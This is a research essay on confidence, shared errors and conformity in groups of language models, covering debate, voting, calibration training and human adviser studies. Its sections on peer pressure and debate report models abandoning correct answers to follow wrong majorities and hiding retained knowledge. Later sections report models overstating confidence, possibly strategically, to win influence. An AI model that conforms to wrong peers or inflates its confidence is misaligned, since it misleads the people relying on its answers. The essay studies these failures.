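Choosing models from different makers seems an obvious way to reduce shared errors, but the benefit is often small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

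p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the models' judgments were read another way, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes of the models' internal activations, so they may not carry over exactly to a group that votes on written answers. Mixed panels of AI judges have a similar problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different makers and 0.40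 between Gemini judges.

Other results are more favorable to mixing. Chen found that a mixed group of similarly accurate models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than repeated answers from the best single model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks than groups of similar ability. On MMLU-Pro, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups gave 1.2 fewer right answers there and left 5.5 more questions without a majority. That may still be worthwhile for a group that can refer undecided questions to a person.

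Confidence does not reliably identify the remaining errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When they gave the same wrong answer, average confidence was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. This resembles Koriat's finding, but it is based on very few questions, and the models did not give matching wrong answers significantly more often than expected by chance.

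Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect false claims that two models had both accepted. One check, which needs no answer key, presents each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses the error if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent.

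A score based on the probes' confidence did better, separating false agreements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.77, and a detector trained on labeled examples reached 0.82. On unfamiliar sets of claims, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. So unlike Koriat's students, an engineer can get some warning when models agree on a mistake, but the warning is weak for kinds of questions the detector has no examples of.

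### When models discuss a misleading question

Hu put groups of language models in the situation Koriat had created for pairs of students. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how many of its peers had chosen each option, and could revise its answer in three further rounds. Some groups also saw their peers' average confidence. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and from ARC, which tests school science.

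| Share of questions on which the final consensus was right | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that started mostly wrong | 0% to 32% | 0% to 36% |
| Groups that started mostly right | 71% to 100% | 94% to 100% |

The ranges cover eight runs on each set of questions. A vote before the discussion would also have failed on most questions where the group started mostly wrong, so the discussion may not have lost the group many right answers. But it did remove the dissent that could have warned a user. When a few models started with the right answer and the majority was wrong, the minority lost 71% to 100% of the time, although each run had only about 5 to 21 such cases.

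Groups of 24 models locked into wrong answers about as often as groups of six. Mixing three different models didn't help either. On TruthfulQA, mixed groups were right 60% to 66% of the time, while their best member alone was right 71% to 77% of the time. On ARC, mixed groups were right 80% to 87% of the time, and their best member 86% to 90%. The members differed in ability, however, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of diversity.

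Showing the models their peers' confidence did not change how often they locked into a wrong answer. Hu concludes that the models were following the majority rather than the most confident member. This is evidence that shared errors can lead a group to a wrong answer even when confidence has no influence.

A simple model of the process suggests how many members must start out right. Let p be the share of the group with the right answer. The others are wrong, but only a fraction μ of them agree on the most common wrong answer. Let r be the average confidence of wrong members divided by that of right ones. If members adopt whichever answer has more confidence behind it, the right answer wins when

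p > μr(1 − p), that is, when p > μr / (1 + μr)

Hu measured an average μ of 0.61 and an average r of 0.95, which puts the tipping point at about 37%. It is below 50% because the wrong members are split among several options. An r of 0.95 means wrong models were nearly as confident as right ones. If they had been only half as confident, the tipping point would have been about 23% in a group that acted on confidence, but Hu's groups did not act on it.

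Hu then simulated a filter to block harmful revisions. The filter's performance is limited by how well the model can distinguish its right first answers from its wrong ones. On the hardest questions, where at least four in five members start out wrong, the simulated groups always locked into a wrong answer without a filter. They still did so 98% of the time at an AUROC of 0.64 and 41% of the time at 0.89, the best Hu measured in a real model. Reducing the rate to 5% required an AUROC of about 0.96.

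That figure is an estimate from a simulation of very large groups whose members weigh confidence, so it is not a threshold for real debates. Hu's actual groups were small and mostly came from a single model family. Their members also gave no reasons. But Koriat's students could give reasons, and they still did worse on misleading questions after talking.

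## What moves a group besides confidence

The fourth premise of the argument for following confidence is that the group acts on it. In Koriat's experiments with real pairs, the more confident partner won only 58% to 65% of disagreements, compared with the roughly 50% expected if confidence made no difference.

### Arguments that prove an answer

In Koriat's tasks, neither partner could prove the other wrong, but in some tasks this is possible. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone who has the right answer, 5 cents, can show them that 10 cents would bring the total to $1.20. Psychologists call tasks with a provable answer intellective and tasks without one judgmental.

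The psychologist Patrick Laughlin set out four conditions under which a member with the right answer can win over a group that is wrong:

1. The members accept a common system of rules, such as arithmetic, for deciding what is right.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognize the right answer when someone explains it.
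4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

If all four conditions hold, one member with the solution may be enough. Suppose five people work independently and each has a 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 67%, but the chance that a majority does is only 6%. The most-confident rule could match the 67% only if the most confident member were always one who had the solution.

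Groups might do well on intellective tasks because good arguments persuade people, or because the most confident member imposes an answer that happens to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested the effect of arguments separately in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). In two experiments, they gave individuals an argument against their own answer to an intellective problem. Many switched to the right answer, even though the arguments had no markers of confidence.

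However, Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, found that confidence predicted members' influence even on tasks with demonstrable answers. The two findings are compatible, because someone who has worked out a proof is likely to be both more confident and more persuasive. Confidence would then predict influence even if the others responded only to the proof. The experiments by Trouche and colleagues show that arguments can change people's minds without help from confidence, but they don't show that confidence has no effect when people can see it. They also don't show what happens on judgmental tasks, where nobody has a proof to offer.

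People are much more likely to adopt the right answer when they can discuss it than when they only see it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, say discussion succeeds because arguing lets members examine the evidence behind an opinion instead of relying on signs of reliability such as confidence or rank.

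### Equal say for unequal partners

People also tend to give a partner an equal say, whether or not the partner is equally skilled. A 2015 experiment in Denmark, Iran and China measured this equality bias in pairs who made joint decisions about what they saw. The researchers estimated the weight each person gave the partner's opinion and compared it with the weight that would have served the pair best. In all three countries, people weighted the two opinions almost equally regardless of the difference in ability, even when they received explicit feedback about the gap or could earn money for being accurate together.

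Bahrami's formula for a pair's joint sensitivity, (s₁ + s₂) / √2, assumes that both partners' judgments get equal weight. The best weights are proportional to each partner's sensitivity and would give √(s₁² + s₂²). Equal weighting loses nothing if the partners are equally sensitive, but it loses 5% of the achievable sensitivity if the weaker partner is half as sensitive as the better one, and 17% if the weaker partner is a fifth as sensitive. A group that weights its members equally gains little from learning who its best member is.

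### How many peers disagree

Language models respond strongly to how many peers give the same answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read short messages from six simulated peers, and answer again. The peers gave answers without reasons. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one.

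| Model | Right answers abandoned: split peers | Right answers abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: split peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

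Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revisions by 47 points compared with split peers, while unanimous right peers raised corrections by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because unanimity took the most popular wrong answer from one vote to six but the right answer only from three to six. The researchers also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

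When their first answer was wrong, models adopted an answer shared by all six peers about as often whether it was right or wrong. They switched to the right option 51.5% of the time when all six gave it, and to another wrong option 56.8% of the time when all six gave that. The number of peers giving an answer mattered more than whether it was right. After revising, models reported slightly less confidence when their peers were unanimous than when they were split.

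When their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 63.9% of their right answers. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reconsider at the end lowered it to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers they corrected when their peers were unanimously right also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%.

Larger models are not reliably better at resisting peers who agree on a wrong answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested four models on questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. The smallest Qwen model was far more resistant than the largest.

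| Model | Gave in to three wrong peers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% |

These rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer, but 89% of the time when Ni and Zou hid that answer. A model may also retain the original information after changing its answer. All the models that gave in, except Llama, still had a clear trace in their internal activations of the unstated fact behind their first answer, such as the country Spain. Llama had one too when its first answer was hidden. A unanimous final vote can therefore hide information that supports a different answer.

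### Who the peers are

The same wrong answer affects a model differently depending on which group the prompt puts the peers in. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. The prompt divided the participants into AI assistants and humans, into model families, or into Blue and Green groups that differed only in name.

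Without group labels, models adopted the peers' wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the majority came from the model's own group and 7.6% when it came from the other group. Meaningless color labels increased resistance the most, lowering the rate to 4.2% when the peers belonged to the other color. Labeling the majority as human, however, had no significant effect.

Soffer and colleagues then added an ally who gave the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people, one such ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but among the models, an ally could increase it.

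| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models conformed more to their own group when they had an ally from the other group, even though the ally was right. These effects were modest on average, and the models varied. Llama-3.2-3B gave in to unlabeled peers 40.8% of the time, and no other model did so more than 16.9% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning halved the average rate of giving in to unlabeled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership.

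Rank has a smaller effect than unanimity. Bang and Frith note that people often treat status as a sign of reliability. Qu and colleagues tested whether models do the same by giving one of the six peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director". When the peers were split, the title raised harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered corrections from 32.7% to 30.4%. When they were unanimous, it raised both rates by about two percentage points.

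In another test, the number of peers with titles increased from one to five. The rate at which models switched to the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. This is weak evidence about the effect of titles, because the peers without titles always gave the opposing answer. Adding titles therefore also increased the share of peers who supported the titled peers' answer, from one in six to five in six.

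### Models that exchange reasons

The peers in these experiments gave only answers, so a model had no argument to evaluate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles with provable answers to study models that gave reasons. Each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The models must work out every character's role from what the characters say.

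Teams usually had three models. Each model first proposed a full solution. The team then discussed one character at a time, and each model could revise that character's role before the team moved on. The average member solved far more puzzles after the debate than before.

| Characters in the puzzle | Members right before debate | Members right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% |
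| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% |

Letting the models see one another's confidence did not significantly change accuracy. The estimated effect was 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The accuracy of the members' first answers predicted success much more strongly.

The number of peers still mattered. Models that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but in one team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. This fits Laughlin's third condition, since a weak model may not recognize a sound argument.

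Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, grade the soundness of the arguments. Models that followed sound arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. But a grader that can solve the puzzle may rate arguments as sound because they lead to the right answer, which would make this result partly circular. The experiment also lacked a comparison in which each model went through the puzzle character by character without peers, so some of the large improvement may come from working more slowly rather than from hearing other models' arguments.

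### Whether exchange adds anything to a vote

*Debate or Vote* argues that exchanging answers does not in itself make models more accurate, and that most of the gains attributed to debate come from the vote at the end. It supports this with a theorem about a simplified debate:

1. Each member keeps a tally of points for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points.
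2. After each round, the member adds one point for every answer it saw, including its own.
3. All members start with the same tally and see everyone's answers.

Suppose five members each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, they will see three right answers and two wrong ones. Adding these gives six points out of ten, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, the share could rise to 80% or fall to 30%, but its average stays the same. If pₜ is a member's probability of being right in round t, then

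E[pₜ | everything up to round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The theorem applies to each member but not to the final vote, which can get worse. In this example, the accuracy of a majority vote falls from 68.3% before the exchange to 66.7% after one round, because members who have seen the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake.

The theorem depends on the second assumption, which gives a right answer as much influence as a wrong one. Members in this model never check reasons, so a proof has no more effect than a guess. The theorem therefore shows that debate cannot raise average accuracy if members only count answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do more than that.

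In experiments with five copies of the same model, voting without debate did better on average over seven tests.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Some earlier results favoring debate over voting may reflect how researchers extracted the answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when researchers used an older method to extract answers from the text. When the models had to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

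The theorem predicts that the average accuracy of individual copies will stay flat across rounds, but it did not always do so. The Qwen copies stayed at 80.2% on medical questions from the first round to the fifth, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. One remedy was to let a copy keep its answer whenever that answer matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote without debate.

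A flat average would not prove that models update as the theorem assumes, because models that never change their answers would also produce a flat average. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, rarely ended a debate with a different answer. Teams of two or three debated 50 opinion questions with fixed answer options. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a member chose the same option at the end as at the start.

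The models' wording changed much more than their choices. When instructed to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when instructed to be hostile. In two models whose probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the option a model already held barely moved after a peer objected.

The theorem is consistent with such stubbornness if members start with very large tallies, because adding a few points would hardly change them. But members like that would not give in to three or six peers as readily as many models do. Qian's questions also have no right answer, so they can't be used to test whether debate makes models more accurate. On the logic puzzles, which do have right answers, the average member's accuracy rose by 22 to 42 points, an improvement we would not expect from members who only counted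 answers.

### Training models to use confidence

If models do not act on one another's confidence by default, developers can train them to do so. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take their peers' confidence into account when revising. One part of the reward was for a right answer. The other was proportional to

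z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where w is the stated confidence, converted to a number between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model earns the most on average by stating its actual chance of being right.

They also extended the theorem from *Debate or Vote* so that members add points in proportion to each answer's confidence, instead of one point per answer. If more confident answers are more often right, each member's expected accuracy rises from round to round. In the earlier example, if right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, each member's average chance of being right rises from 60% to 64% after one round. If the confidences are reversed, as they tend to be on misleading questions, it falls to 56%.

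Zhu and colleagues also tried starting debates with more varied answers by sampling ten and selecting five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The table shows how many points debate with trained confidence gained over a plain majority vote.

| Test | Qwen, confidence only | Qwen, confidence and varied start | Llama, confidence only | Llama, confidence and varied start |
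|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The average gain was 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the model and method. The training did not use GPQA or ARC-Challenge, so the improvement extends beyond familiar kinds of question.

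Confidence probably accounts for only part of these gains, because the training also rewarded right answers. A fairer comparison is with models that started from varied answers and were trained to pick the right one, but were not rewarded for confidence. Adding that reward improved accuracy by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Every debate was between copies of the same model with the same training, so the experiments do not show whether a model that has learned to act on its copies' confidence should trust a different model that reports the same confidence.

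## Whether confidence stays honest when it wins influence

The fifth premise of the argument for following confidence is that members report their true confidence even when overstating it would give them more influence. A member has an incentive to exaggerate if it benefits whenever the group adopts its answer, right or wrong. A penalty for inaccurate confidence discourages this, and a short calculation shows where the two incentives balance.

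### How much exaggeration pays

Suppose a member has a chance p of being right and reports confidence q. Turned into a reward, the Brier score pays −(q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is highest when q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a speaker earns the highest reward on average by stating the probability it believes.

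Now add a reward of λq for influence, so that each extra point of confidence earns the member something regardless of the answer. The expected reward becomes

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + λq

Its slope with respect to q is −2(q − p) + λ, which is zero at

q = p + λ/2

With λ = 0.2, a member with a 60% chance of being right does best by reporting 70%. The exaggeration raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.01 but gains 0.02 in influence. Any positive λ makes some exaggeration worthwhile, because the added Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration and so is tiny when the exaggeration is small.

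A λ of 0.2 is a fairly modest incentive. If a rival's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, each extra percentage point of confidence raises an agent's chance of winning the disagreement by two percentage points, so a prize of 0.1 for winning gives λ = 0.2. That prize is a tenth of the gap between the best and worst possible Brier scores.

If every member has the same λ, the most-confident rule still works fairly well. Everyone adds ten points, so the order stays the same until true confidence reaches 90%, above which everyone reports 100%. Log-odds weighting is distorted more. A pure guess, reported as 60%, gets a weight of 0.41 instead of 0, and a vote reported at 100% gets an infinite weight. Both rules go wrong when members' incentives differ. A member with λ = 0.4 reports a true 60% as 80% and beats an honest member at 75%.

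### Advisers who compete for clients

Human advisers are more overconfident when they have to compete. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which people tried to sell their advice. In the first, several advisers competed for buyers, and in the second, each adviser was paired with one customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third experiment, competition increased overconfidence even when the advisers differed in quality.

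Popular accounts of an experiment by Moore, apparently of the same design, describe how the exaggeration grew. Volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs, for money, and could first buy advice from one of four other volunteers. Ariely says the advisers spread percentages over ranges of weight, putting perhaps 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and the rest on other ranges. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights they had chosen. According to a news report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, the more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers then gave increasingly precise answers. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect.

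Buyers in other experiments showed the same preference. Wake Forest University (2001) describes a study in which two financial advisers judged the same stocks and one expressed more confidence that they would rise. Two thirds of the participants, all college students, said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

Confident people also attain status more readily, according to a 2012 study by Anderson, Brion and colleagues that Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) cite in *Cheap talk and credibility*. People often treat status as a sign of reliability, so someone who gains influence by exaggerating their confidence on one question may keep that influence on the next.

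Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, tracked how advisers adjusted their confidence from one round to the next. A client was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn and had two advisers. Each round went as follows:

1. The client chose which adviser to follow.
2. Both advisers saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn.
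3. Each adviser gave advice on a ten-level scale, from certainly black to certainly white.
4. Everyone saw both pieces of advice, and the client opened the urn that the chosen adviser had recommended.

A computer played the client and the rival adviser for three groups totaling 119 participants. In a fourth group, 48 people played all the roles in threes.

In the computer-run groups, the advisers claimed more certainty than the squares justified, and they exaggerated more in rounds when the client had chosen their rival (p = 0.002). They exaggerated most when their recent advice had been better than the rival's but the client had ignored them. This last pattern appeared in all four groups, even though advisers in two of the groups were paid the same amount however often the client chose them.

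Misreading a grid that was visible for half a second could explain the general overconfidence, but not why it grew when the client turned to someone else. This increase fits a strategy that Bayarri and DeGroot had derived earlier, in which an adviser without influence makes bold forecasts to win the client over, and an adviser with influence makes cautious ones to keep it. But the increase was much smaller than the general overconfidence, and about a third of the participants instead became more confident when chosen.

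For a group that corrects its members' confidence, this means one person's λ can change over time. Once the client began to ignore the advisers, corrections fitted while the client still listened to them would be too weak for most advisers and too strong for the rest.

Overconfidence can also spread between people. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues found in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* that people randomly assigned to work in pairs converged on similar levels of overconfidence about how well they ranked. This resembles the confidence matching that Bang and colleagues observed, but here the partners shared an error about their own ability.

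### When listeners punish overconfidence

Listeners can hold exaggerated confidence against a speaker if they find out about it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In an experiment summarized by the British Psychological Society, people read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something they had done earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy, and then rely on that evidence instead.

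Sah and colleagues tested what happens when this evidence is hard to get. In their second experiment, 377 people guessed the weights of five people in photographs, and better guesses improved their chance of winning a prize. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right all five times or wrong all five times. Some participants learned how accurate the advice had been after each photograph, some never learned, and others could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they were trying to win.

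The table shows how far participants moved their guesses toward the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | p = 0.20 |
| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | p = 0.011 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | p = 0.003 |

With free feedback, an adviser's influence depended on accuracy, and confidence had no significant effect. Without feedback, influence depended on confidence instead of accuracy. Participants who could pay for feedback bought it an average of 0.63 times for confident advisers and 1.58 times for unconfident ones, so confident advisers faced less of the checking that could have exposed their errors.

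Even when feedback was free, participants only partly penalized overconfidence. They rated confident, wrong advisers as less credible than unconfident advisers who were equally wrong, and gave them the lowest ratings overall, but followed both to a statistically similar extent. Feedback therefore removed the extra influence advisers gained by sounding sure, but did not clearly make them less influential than unconfident advisers, at least while participants had no other adviser to turn to.

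Some listeners are wary of high confidence even without feedback on an adviser's accuracy. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that more reflective people rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seemed highly certain.

How much checking is enough depends on the reward for influence. Suppose the Brier penalty applies only when someone checks the answer, which happens with probability e. The best report is then

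q = p + λ/(2e)

With λ = 0.2, a member with a 60% chance of being right should report 70% if someone always checks, 80% if someone checks half the time, and 100% if someone checks a quarter of the time.

Exposure works only if the right answer comes to light, someone compares it with the stated confidence, and the member will need to be believed again. It also takes many answers, unless the exaggeration is large. The wrong advisers in the experiment missed five times in a row, and most of those misses would have been unmistakable if the advisers had claimed 95% confidence. A member who reports 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a one in four chance of looking honest over 20 answers, and about a one in 40 chance over 100.

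Exaggerated objections to a drug order are harder to expose than exaggerated approvals. A patient's reaction may reveal that an approval was exaggerated, but a hospital that stops an order may never learn whether the order was safe.

### How training inflates a model's confidence

A language model can become overconfident without anything like an adviser's motives, because training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this scheme gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

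Such a reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing in training ties that confidence to accuracy. This is the case e = 0 in the formula above, where even a very weak reward for sounding sure makes 100% the best confidence to report.

Human approval can provide that push, because developers also train models on people's judgments of which of several replies is best. If the raters prefer confidence, as the students did in financial advisers, confident replies will earn more reward whether or not they are right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) cites research by Leng and colleagues showing that training on human preferences biases models toward expressing high certainty even when they are wrong.

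### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues propose paying the model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. Their reward is y − (q − y)², and its expected value is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

The reward needs both parts. With the Brier term alone, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would earn −0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence would earn 0. The scoring rule's penalty must also be bounded. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, again less than a deliberately wrong one.

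The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: right | AUROC | ECE |
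|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The scores in the second row are what a model would get if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. The model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, its ECE was 0.37, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Ordinary training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose, which fits Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary training hurts calibration.

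The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, it roughly halved the error to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Prompting the model trained only on right answers to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

When the researchers trained the model on mathematics instead, the Brier term cut the ECE on mathematical problems from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. A second model, trained separately to predict whether the first one's answers were right, matched that ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). A group that has to choose between answers might therefore do better with the separate predictor, if it has the compute to run two models.

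Damani and colleagues also had the model trained on HotpotQA answer each question several times, then combined its answers. Weighting the votes by confidence gave better results than a plain majority vote or choosing the most confident answer. However, 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that calibration rewards do not always improve the results of a vote.

### Debaters who both expect to win

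A model that is calibrated when it answers alone may not stay calibrated in a contest. Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate policy questions in pairs. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each speech it privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Debaters could see their opponent's speeches from earlier rounds, but not from the current round.

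Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%, no matter which model is stronger. The researchers ran 60 debates between different models and 60 debates in each of three versions where a model debated a copy of itself.

| Debate | Average after opening | Average after final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
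| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, each shown the other's figure | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Average confidence rose in every version, even though both sides heard objections to their case. Human debaters start out overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

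The debates had no reliable verdicts, since the AI judges often disagreed with one another and with themselves, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. This does not undermine the main result, which depends only on the two debaters' estimated chances of winning adding up to more than 100%. But a debater could expect to win with a case it rates as weak, so these estimates measure overconfidence about persuasion rather than about being right.

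The results are also weak evidence that models exaggerate for the sake of influence. Opening confidence was no higher when the opponent could see it (p = 0.708) than when it was private and could not sway anyone. Prasad and Nguyen suspect some strategic reporting in the public version, because the models' written reasoning contradicted their stated figure more often there. Among cases where the reasoning included a number, however, the rate was only slightly higher, at 20.4% compared with 17.6% when copies debated with private figures. Overconfidence from training would explain most of the pattern just as well.

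Asking each debater to consider why its opponent might win limited the rise in confidence to about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Calibrated alone, then rewarded for prevailing

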